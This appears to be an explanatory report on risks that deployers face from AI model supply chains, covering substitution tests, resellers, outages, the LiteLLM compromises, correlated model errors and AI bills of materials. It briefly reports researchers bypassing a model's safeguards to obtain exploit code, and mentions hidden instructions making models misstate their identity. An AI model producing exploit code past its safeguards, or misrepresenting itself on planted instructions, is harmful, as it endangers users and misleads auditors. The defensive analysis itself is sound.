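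If two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match in 12, and mixed pairs match in 9, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be near zero. To find out how large *D* could get by chance, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them into two random groups and recalculate *D*.

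In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a real difference. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so a change meant for one kind of work may show up in another. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few deployers would care about.

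In the summer of 2024, the team then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them as different from Meta's published weights, even though it allowed for two levels of precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would have. But a flag shows only that there is a difference, which might come from a setting rather than another model, and differences in output were only moderately related to differences in accuracy. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The team disclosed this in the paper and said it had not shared the work with the company before publication.

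For a closed model, the deployer has no trusted copy to compare the service's answers with. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing them with the service's own earlier answers, which can show that something has changed but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. If the insurer's vendor ran the test every week, it would expect two or three false alarms a year at the 5% level, or about one every two years at the 1% level. After an alarm, the vendor could rerun the settled claims to find out whether the change matters.

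### Resellers

Some sellers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They identified 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

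The team bought access to eight models from each of three services, 24 in all. It sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) looked like a different model from the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Another three matched the advertised model, but with unusually large differences.

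To measure the method's errors, the team set up six services of its own, three honest and three that substituted another model. The method wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false flag, so chance alone can't explain the eleven that were flagged. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so some of the matches may be mistakes or have another explanation.

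The model's identity was also a poor guide to its quality. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A deployer who checked only the name would have missed this failure, the worst in the study. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a test of graduate-level science, though it did much worse in competition mathematics, so the science test alone would not have revealed a substitution.

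### Partial and disguised substitution

A provider can make cheating much harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test performed poorly even when every answer came from the quantized model, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported for a similar setup.

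Other methods have simpler weaknesses. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the answers gave at most a family name, and a hidden instruction could often make a model claim another identity. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style could not tell originals from quantized copies. A provider can also evade benchmark tests by detecting well-known questions and sending only those to the real model. Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens gives a stronger signal, but it requires a trusted copy of the model and a service that returns the probabilities. Anthropic's service, for example, did not return them when the team checked in March 2025.

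*API-TAIL* tries to detect partial substitution without flagging honest providers who use different settings. Its method runs the claimed model locally and measures how improbable each returned answer is under that model. Each token's surprise is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the token. This is the same quantity as the loss in training. The method adds up the difference between actual and expected surprise over the answer, then divides the sum by its standard deviation to get a score. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 700 would. The auditor sets the limit on that count by testing 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the real model.

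In tests with 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. With the same allowance for honest variation, the company's adapted version of model equality testing detected none of the 10% substitutions tested.

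The exceptions involved an older Qwen model. With answers of ordinary length, the method caught this model 69% of the time when it came from one provider. When the model came from Qwen's own platform at a 10% share, the method never caught it, even with 400 requests. The method's developer ran all these comparisons, so an independent repeat would be useful. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so the insurer's vendor could use it on a hosted version of its open-weight fallback, but not on the laboratory's closed model.

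The effect of a disguised substitution depends on the task. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on general knowledge, compared with 78.2% for the original. On difficult mathematics, the copy of the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 15.2%, compared with 20.4% for the original. A deployer that can't detect the 70B substitution may be overpaying, but its product probably works about as well as before.

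### Pinning, hashes, signatures and attested hardware

Statistical tests look for signs of a change after it has happened. Four other measures offer more direct assurance, though of different things:

| Measure | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The provider has promised to serve a particular dated version | Whether it does so, and whether the software around the model has changed |
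| Hash | A file is identical to the one the deployer tested | Who made the model and how, and whether a remote service is using that file |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key issued the file | What the model learned, and whether the key's holder knows |
| Attested hardware | A processor loaded particular software and weights | Whether the software and weights are any good |

Version pinning would have protected a customer from a planned replacement of the model until the provider retired the pinned version. It would not have helped with Anthropic's faults, because the version had not changed.

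A signature links a file's hash to its issuer. The issuer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. This protects a deployer from a tampered copy on a download site, but it doesn't reveal the model's history. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi K2.5, and a valid signature on the model wouldn't have disclosed it either. A developer can also sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data.

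Attested hardware offers a way to check which model a remote service is running when the customer can't inspect the model file. The processor runs the model in a sealed area, a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't alter unnoticed. It computes hashes of what it has loaded and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signed hashes against the expected values. In principle, a laboratory could use this to prove, without revealing the weights, that it is running the same closed model as last month.

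Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to produce the first token. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. These slowdowns are modest, but a leading model runs on many processors, and the team did not test that arrangement. The alternative, a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, is much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove that a small image model had computed a single prediction correctly.

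The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to take part. Someone also has to publish the expected hashes and identify the software each one corresponds to. Even then, attestation would not have prevented a fault like Anthropic's if the approved software contained the bug.

The insurer's vendor can ask the laboratory for notice of changes to the serving software as well as the weights. The vendor should also store, with each claim, the date and the version name that the service returns. If the laboratory later discloses that the service performed poorly for a week in August, the vendor will know which claims the insurer has to check again.

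## What happens when many systems depend on the same component?

When a laboratory's model gets worse for a week, it affects every vendor that calls it and every insurer behind those vendors. Engineers call the simultaneous failure of systems that share a component a common-mode failure. It matters most to a company that pays for a backup, because the backup may contain the component that failed.

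Four kinds of event can make systems that depend on the same component fail together. In an outage, a service stops for minutes or hours. In a withdrawal, a provider stops offering a model, temporarily or for good. In a compromise, an attacker alters a component that other people install. In a shared error, several models make the same mistake on the same input.

| Event | First sign for a deployer | A backup helps only if it |
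|---|---|---|
| Outage | Requests fail | Runs on different machines, cloud and network services |
| Withdrawal | A notice, or failed requests | Comes under a different contract, and sometimes a different government |
| Compromise | Usually a public warning, after the damage | Doesn't use the altered component |
| Shared error | None, unless someone checks the answers | Makes different mistakes |

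### What a second vendor is worth

Suppose the insurer hires a second claims vendor as a backup, and each vendor's tool is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both vendors call the same laboratory's model, and that model's outages account for 0.9 of each vendor's 1 percentage point of downtime. Only the remaining 0.1 point is independent, so the chance that both are down is roughly

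0.009 + 0.001² ≈ 0.9%

which is about 79 hours a year. The second vendor now spares the insurer about 9 hours of downtime instead of 87.

Even a small amount of shared downtime can account for most of the time both vendors are down. If they had only 0.1 percentage points of downtime in common, both would be down for 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.108% of the year, or about 9.5 hours, which is 11 times the independent figure. Each vendor could truthfully advertise 99% availability in all three cases. The insurer could ask both vendors which model and cloud they use, or it could compare their outage logs. Comparing logs doesn't require the vendors to disclose anything about the model, but a rare overlap might take years to appear.

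### Two outages

OpenAI's report on its outage of December 11, 2024 describes a common-mode failure inside one company. Engineers rolled out new monitoring software, which made every machine send demanding requests to the system that manages its cluster. The requests overloaded the management systems of most large clusters, and the machines could no longer find one another on the network. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the programming interface that other companies' products call all failed or ran badly between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI had tested the software, but on a cluster too small to show the problem. Its engineers had trouble removing the software because they needed the overloaded management systems to do it.

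A customer whose fallback was another OpenAI model had no working fallback that afternoon. Customers could not see that one change to OpenAI's machines could make all of its services fail, and knowing the models' training data or parameter counts would not have helped.

Competing companies can also share a supplier. Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. On November 18, 2025, a fault there cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. According to Cloudflare's report, the trouble began at 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A change to a database had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots, which crashed the program that reads the file. Someone who paid for Claude in case ChatGPT went down could have lost both for about three hours. Even a backup provider that shares nothing with the main one may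 slow down if a large outage sends it too many customers at once.

For the insurer, a four-hour afternoon outage is mostly a nuisance. It handles a thousand claims a week, or about six an hour around the clock, so about 24 claims would wait until the evening. The same outage would be much more disruptive for a hospital that transcribes notes during surgery.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, used by a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in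 real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were given no date, only a promise to restore access as quickly as possible.

The government restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. This is Anthropic's own account, so it isn't neutral. If it is right, though, even a deployer who knew everything about Fable 5 could hardly have predicted that the government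 would restrict this model but not the others.

The suspension probably did limited damage, because few products could have come to depend on a model in three days. The order also covered only the two newest models, so customers could go back to an older Claude. A second model from the same provider would have been enough as a backup here, though it was useless in OpenAI's 2024 outage. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept running in both cases.

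The product that returned in July was also slightly different. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic tells users when this happens. A deployer that tested Fable 5 on June 10 would still have needed to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

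### The cutoff that Cursor avoided

Cursor's customers had much more warning that they might lose OpenAI's models, though in the end they kept them. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a code-editor company, in mid-August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which Cursor offered its models, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given past breaches by Elon Musk's companies. It gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but said Cursor would get no future models.

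On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how customers can use the models and their outputs. Clubic notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

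Developers therefore kept the OpenAI models they already had, but for about three months they didn't know whether they would. Even after a completed cutoff, they could have kept using supported models in Cursor with access keys bought directly from OpenAI, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out in September.

The threat to Cursor's customers came from a clause in a contract they were not party to. The insurer is in the same position because it has no contract with the laboratory. It could ask its vendor when the laboratory may end their agreement, how much notice the laboratory must give, and whether a change of ownership makes a difference, none of which a model card would cover.

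### Retirement and the cost of switching

Providers also routinely retire old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and four related models from its programming interface on December 11, 2026. Requests for a retired model fail, and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A vendor that missed the notice would find out within minutes of the shutdown. Google instead planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from December 1, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains. The customer's product keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost can change, and a vendor that missed this notice could run an untested model for weeks.

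Switching models is often technically easy. TecAdmin says changing the model's name is enough for most code, although some settings differ. For example, GPT-5 accepts a "minimal" reasoning level that some of the replacements don't, and one replacement requires a different interface when it uses software tools.

A large percentage increase in price can still be a small amount of money. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5. The insurer's tool uses 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per claim, so its weekly bill would rise from $0.70 to $2.50. For a company with a million times that volume, the increase would be $1.8 million a week.

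Testing takes more work than either. Suppose the vendor runs 3,000 settled claims through the old and new models and their results differ on 5%. If an adjuster needs ten minutes for each of those 150 claims, the review takes 25 hours. That is manageable with six months' notice but not during a four-hour outage, so a fallback has to pass its tests before anyone needs it. The listed replacement can also change. On November 13, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but on December 1 it listed GPT-6.2 Sol, so a vendor that had promptly tested the first might have wanted to start again.

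Surveys suggest that companies use several models but seldom change provider. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies in 2025, and 37% said they used five or more models. In a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of teams had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Both are venture capital firms that invest in AI companies, and Menlo's investments include Anthropic. The figures also don't show how many companies have a working fallback. A company may use one model for programming and another for customer service without ever trying to swap them, and a team that stays with its provider may simply be satisfied.

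### The attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from different providers, is a natural choice for a company that wants to switch between them easily. But a company that uses it this way may keep the access keys for all those providers on one machine.

In the attack that Cesarano and Monperrus mention, on March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main site for downloading Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the files were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code stole passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and technology chief, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the company had worked with PyPI to delete the packages by 16:00.

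LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran when preparing each release. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to get into LiteLLM's publishing process. A deployer could therefore be harmed by a flaw in Trivy without having installed it. Some deployers may not have known they used LiteLLM either, because other packages, such as software for building AI agents, can install it automatically.

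Companies that had fixed the version of LiteLLM they used were safe in March, while those whose software automatically installed the latest one were at risk. The official container image, a ready-to-run package of LiteLLM and everything it needs, specified its versions and was unaffected. Although the exposure lasted only 40 minutes, anyone who had installed a malicious version faced a long repair, because they had to treat every secret on the machine as stolen and replace it. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes how the company stopped all releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its release process from scratch.

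Another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, came out on October 21. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own release process built, signed and published it. The signature was genuine, so a customer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The malicious version also went out as a container image, the format that had been safe in March. Earlier versions and the private release for enterprise customers were unaffected.

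Staying on an old version would have avoided both attacks, but old versions can have security flaws of their own. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to use a later release once LiteLLM had verified it. It later disclosed a serious flaw in how versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 checked access keys. A company that chose 1.82.6 on this advice and then forgot to update it avoided the March attack but was still exposed to this flaw.

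Waiting a week before installing each new version would have avoided both malicious releases, because PyPI caught the March files within an hour and LiteLLM had contained the October incident by that evening. The delay would also hold up urgent fixes for a week unless someone reviewed them and made exceptions.

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe because its code calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't include the package. The insurer's vendor would need an inventory to answer as quickly.

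### How flagged models spread

A downloaded model can also carry a security flaw from one product to another. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a program that loads such a file may run the instructions. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged for this risk or for other hidden or unsafe behavior. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names, then looked for fine-tuned descendants, software packages and working applications.

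Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 projects. The models also appeared in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face. One model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and some of these kept the unsafe file format.

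The team counted 419 fine-tuned descendants in all, based on labels where uploaders name the base model. Fewer than a third of models on Hugging Face have such a label, so the true number is probably higher.

These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone was attacked. A scanner can flag a file for its unsafe format even if it contains nothing harmful, and a model named in a public project may belong to an experiment that nobody runs. The 1,156 files of non-test Python code that Nguyen and colleagues selected for closer analysis are more worrying. In the recurring patterns of code around these models, the researchers found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. Developers often switched off protective settings or relied on permissive defaults.

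A deployer can stop model files from running hidden instructions by loading only safer file formats. This works even if nobody publishes the training data, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that the model learned in training.

### When different models make the same mistake

A shared error has no start time and produces no incident report, so the best evidence comes from comparing models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

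Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. One likely reason is that much of their training data comes from the same web pages.

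Flawed tests may exaggerate the effect. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, such cases make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few ways to be wrong, so the 60% figure may not apply to a model that writes a letter or a program.

The effect on a system with two models can still be large. Suppose the insurer has a second model check the first, and each gets 5% of claims wrong. If *e* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the chance that both are wrong is

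*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

Both models are wrong on about 2.5 of every 1,000 claims if *ρ* = 0, and on about 26 if *ρ* = 0.5. The first model makes 50 mistakes in either case, but the second could miss about half of them when *ρ* = 0.5, rather than one in twenty. Comparing the models' answers would still reveal some of these shared mistakes, because the two models might choose different wrong categories.

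Errors in a shared component can also affect customers of different companies. If most insurers' tools misread one small repair shop's invoices in the same way, the shop's customers will face fraud checks whichever of those insurers they use. Similarly, if one employer's model misreads an applicant's résumé, the next employer's model may misread it too.

Knowing which models share an ancestor would help the insurer avoid the most obvious overlap, but unrelated models make similar mistakes too. A better method is to run the same 3,000 settled claims through both models. With a 5% error rate, the first should make about 150 mistakes, and the insurer can count how many the second repeats.

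### The case for sharing a component

A shared component can be much better than anything its users would build for themselves. Suppose two vendors each ran their own model instead of calling the laboratory's and, with fewer engineers, were each down 3% of the time, independently of each other. An insurer that used one vendor would lose its tool for about 263 hours a year, compared with 88 when the vendor relied on the laboratory. An insurer that used both would have no working tool for about 8 hours a year, compared with 79 when both vendors relied on the laboratory. Sharing is therefore better for most customers most of the time, but worse for a customer who is paying for a backup and for a regulator whose main concern is a day on which every insurer's tool stops.

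The owner of a shared component can also repair it once for everyone. When OpenAI restored its clusters in December 2024, its customers didn't have to fix anything. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired outside auditors and began paying people who reported flaws, which few companies would do for a small tool of their own. The October attack showed that these measures were not enough, but thousands of companies writing their own versions would not necessarily have done better. They would have been less attractive targets, but they would probably have left more flaws unfixed.

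Publishing a fix can expose customers who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. For this reason, LiteLLM announced a plan to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organizations privately before publishing them. This protects customers who get the fix early, but everyone else has to wait without knowing that the flaw exists.

The insurer can also have its adjusters sort claims by hand, a fallback that does not depend on the laboratory. At five minutes a claim, the 24 claims from a four-hour outage would take them two hours. A suspension as long as Fable 5's would leave them with about 2,700 claims, or some 226 hours of extra work, so the insurer would want a second model, already tested, for a suspension of that length.

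## What should a list of an AI system's parts contain?

The insurer's vendor needs a list of what its tool is made of. The list shows whether a backup contains the part that failed, and it lets the deployer tell whether a security warning applies. Software companies already keep such lists, called software bills of materials (SBOMs), and governments have begun to extend them to AI.

### How a software bill of materials works

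A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. The idea comes from manufacturing, according to *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025). *A Dataset of Software Bill of Materials for Evaluating SBOM Consumption Tools* (2025) gives a sample entry for Log4j with its name (log4j-core), version (2.10.0) and license. An entry can also include the producer, a hash, and an identifier for looking the component up in databases of known flaws.

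Developers usually generate the list automatically when they build the product. When somebody announces a flaw such as Log4Shell, the customer's software searches the lists for the affected component and version. The supplier can then issue a notice on whether the flaw affects its product, since a program may include a faulty component without using the faulty part.

If the list is complete, a component's absence from it is also useful information. The general standard is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner bodies. Under this standard, customers should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list.

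A language model is hard to describe as a list of parts. An engineer can inspect and patch a software library, but a model's weights have no separable parts. The vendor can list the whole model as one component, but that entry reveals very little about the model.

CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is "necessary for the operation of the other". Training data doesn't meet this definition, because a finished model runs just as well after its developer deletes the data. A base model that a developer fine-tuned and then discarded doesn't meet it either. An SBOM could therefore follow the definition exactly and still leave out the data and base model that shaped the finished model's behavior.

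### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The group consists of the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, which worked with the European Commission. Their definition of a dependency also covers a component that is "largely derived from" another, so it includes fine-tuned models. The document has 50 elements in seven clusters:

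| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: who wrote it, when, and with what tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system: its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, properties, training and license |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used at any stage of a model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
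| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security tests and measures such as uptime |

Five of the facts it asks for bear directly on opacity:

- **Lineage** belongs in the model description, including any models that the developer used for fine-tuning or distillation.
- **The number of parameters** is one of the examples under model properties.
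- **Training methods** have their own element, which covers everything from pretraining to reinforcement learning.
- **The hash** identifies the exact model file. Datasets have a separate hash.
- **Dataset provenance** covers who supplied the data, how they collected and processed it, and how they made any synthetic data.

A vendor could easily leave out some of these facts. The model's lineage is listed in the same element as its capabilities and limitations, so a vendor could fill in that element without mentioning any ancestors. It could also enter "transformer" under model properties and omit the model's size.

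The G7 document is voluntary, and the G7 group states that it creates no requirements, standards or legislation. It supplements the general minimum elements, which CISA and its partners updated on July 29, 2026. These are 17 data fields for all software, including AI, and rules on matters such as updates. They add no AI-specific fields and refer readers to the G7 document instead. A vendor that followed both would make an ordinary SBOM for its code and add its models, datasets and other AI components.

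### Filling in the list for two models

Suppose the insurer's vendor uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as its main model and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, as its fallback. OpenAI released both in the same week of August 2025, so differences in what the vendor can fill in for each should come mainly from the type of release. The entries below draw on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, gpt-oss model card and product pages.

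Entries marked "Asserted" either rely on statements by OpenAI that the vendor can't check or cover only part of the element. The vendor can complete the unmarked entries.

| Model element | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Name | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Identifier | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | openai/gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face |
| Version | The dated version above | The code of the exact revision downloaded |
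| Timestamp | August 7, 2025 | August 5, 2025 |
| Producer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Description | Asserted: capabilities and limitations, but no clear lineage | Asserted: capabilities and limitations, but no clear lineage |
| Hash value | Unknown | The vendor computes it from the files |
| Hash algorithm | Unknown | SHA-256 |
| Properties | Unknown: no parameter count or detailed architecture | About 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion active; mixture of experts |
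| Input and output | Text and images in, text out; up to 400,000 tokens | Text in and out; up to about 131,000 tokens |
| Training | Asserted: reinforcement learning for reasoning | Asserted: reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| License | OpenAI's terms of service | Apache 2.0 |
| External references | System card and product pages | Model card |

OpenAI doesn't list the datasets separately for either model, so the second table treats each model's training data as one dataset.

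| Dataset element | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unknown | Unknown |
| Description | Asserted: a private mixture for training | Asserted: a private mixture for training |
| Content | Unknown | Asserted: text, mainly science, code and general knowledge |
| Identifier | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hash | Unknown | Unknown |
| Provenance | Asserted: the public internet, partners, users and human trainers | Asserted: some filtering steps, but not the sources |
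| Statistical properties | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sensitivity | Asserted: filtered to reduce personal information | Unknown |
| Dependency relationship | Asserted: some filtering tools | Asserted: filters reused from GPT-4o |
| License | Unknown | Unknown |

For GPT-5, the vendor can complete 8 of the 23 entries and assert 6, and must write "unknown" for the other 9. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures are 11, 6 and 6. Someone else might classify a few entries differently. Having the weights lets the vendor complete three more entries (the hash, its algorithm and the model's properties), but none about the data. The eight completed entries for GPT-5 are mostly facts that a customer needs anyway to buy and use the model.

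Under the guidance, the list's author enters "unknown" for a hash when it doesn't have the file. Under CISA's general rules, the author should state for every missing field whether it doesn't know the fact or is withholding it. GPT-5's parameter count would therefore be "unknown" in the vendor's list but "withheld" in one from OpenAI. A buyer can then tell whether the author has information to negotiate for.

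The lineage of gpt-oss-20b is unclear even though its weights are public. OpenAI says it used techniques "informed by" its most advanced internal models, including o3. This could mean that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on those models' outputs, or only that it reused the methods. A deployer worried about traits inherited from those models would need to know which.

If the vendor had fine-tuned its copy, it would have to add the fine-tuning data to the list. It could complete most of those ten dataset elements, but only if its engineers had kept notes. The hash of its copy would also no longer match the hash of OpenAI's file.

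Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, had similar trouble filling in a list for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of their questions required information that was unpublished or that they couldn't verify. They suggest allowing the answer "undisclosed by publisher" and recording each entry's source and confidence level. They also suggest separate questions for developers and deployers, since a deployer can't answer questions about training data.

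The team then concentrated on facts that software could check from a model's files. In a trial with gpt-oss-20b, the team's software rejected a file with one changed byte and blocked another that was in an unsafe format. A test for text that the model had already seen was much less successful, scoring 0.646 on a sample of only 30, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Companies need a common format so that their software can read each other's lists. The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation started in 2010, and CycloneDX, which the software security organization OWASP introduced in 2017. Both can now describe models and datasets:

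| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI profile, with fields for training, limitations, safety risk and energy use | A machine-learning component with a structured model card |
| Dataset | A dataset profile, with fields for size, collection, processing and known bias | A data component with hashes and links |
| Link between model and data | Separate relationships for data used in training and in testing | The model card can point to datasets |
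| Lineage | Relationships between ancestors and descendants | A "pedigree" record of a component's ancestors |

*TAIBOM* (2025) argues that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX is adequate for datasets. According to the paper, SPDX treats them as ordinary files and doesn't distinguish training data from test data, while CycloneDX can't show how datasets relate to one another. The criticism of SPDX seems to fit older versions better than version 3.0. The paper also promotes a rival scheme, in which whoever writes the list signs each dataset's record and links it to the trained system.

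Nathanson and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with the 41 fields in their own framework. They found that SPDX overlapped considerably on identity and test results, while CycloneDX matched little beyond basic identity. But many of the framework's fields concern security checks on model files, so a poor match doesn't mean that a format describes models badly. They found no dedicated fields in either format for quantization or for the results of tests on a running model. They also found no place in SPDX for the hashes of a model's files, although *TAIBOM* lists checksums among the fields SPDX uses for datasets.

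*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that the developers of SPDX's AI profiles tested their specification at a large multinational software company in 2024. The fields covered everything on the company's internal checklists for developers, and 60% of the fields in existing model cards could be filled directly from the list. This is the developers' own evaluation at one company, but it suggests that one record could replace some duplicate paperwork. For the insurer, the format matters much less than whether the vendor has the facts. CISA recommends that customers accept any widely used format.

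### How complete are automatically generated lists?

A vendor with many components will want software to write the list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's generator to make lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. About 84% of them were text-generation models.

The generator scores each list out of 100. The model card is worth up to 30 points, external references up to 10, and each of the other three categories up to 20. A list earns points in each category in proportion to the share of fields present, and the generator applies a penalty if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

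Even this average is flattering. Every list got the full 20 points for required fields, such as the version of the format and a serial number, which reveal nothing about the model. Model-card fields were on average only 19.51% complete. Some results for individual fields:

| Field | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| License | 73.14% |
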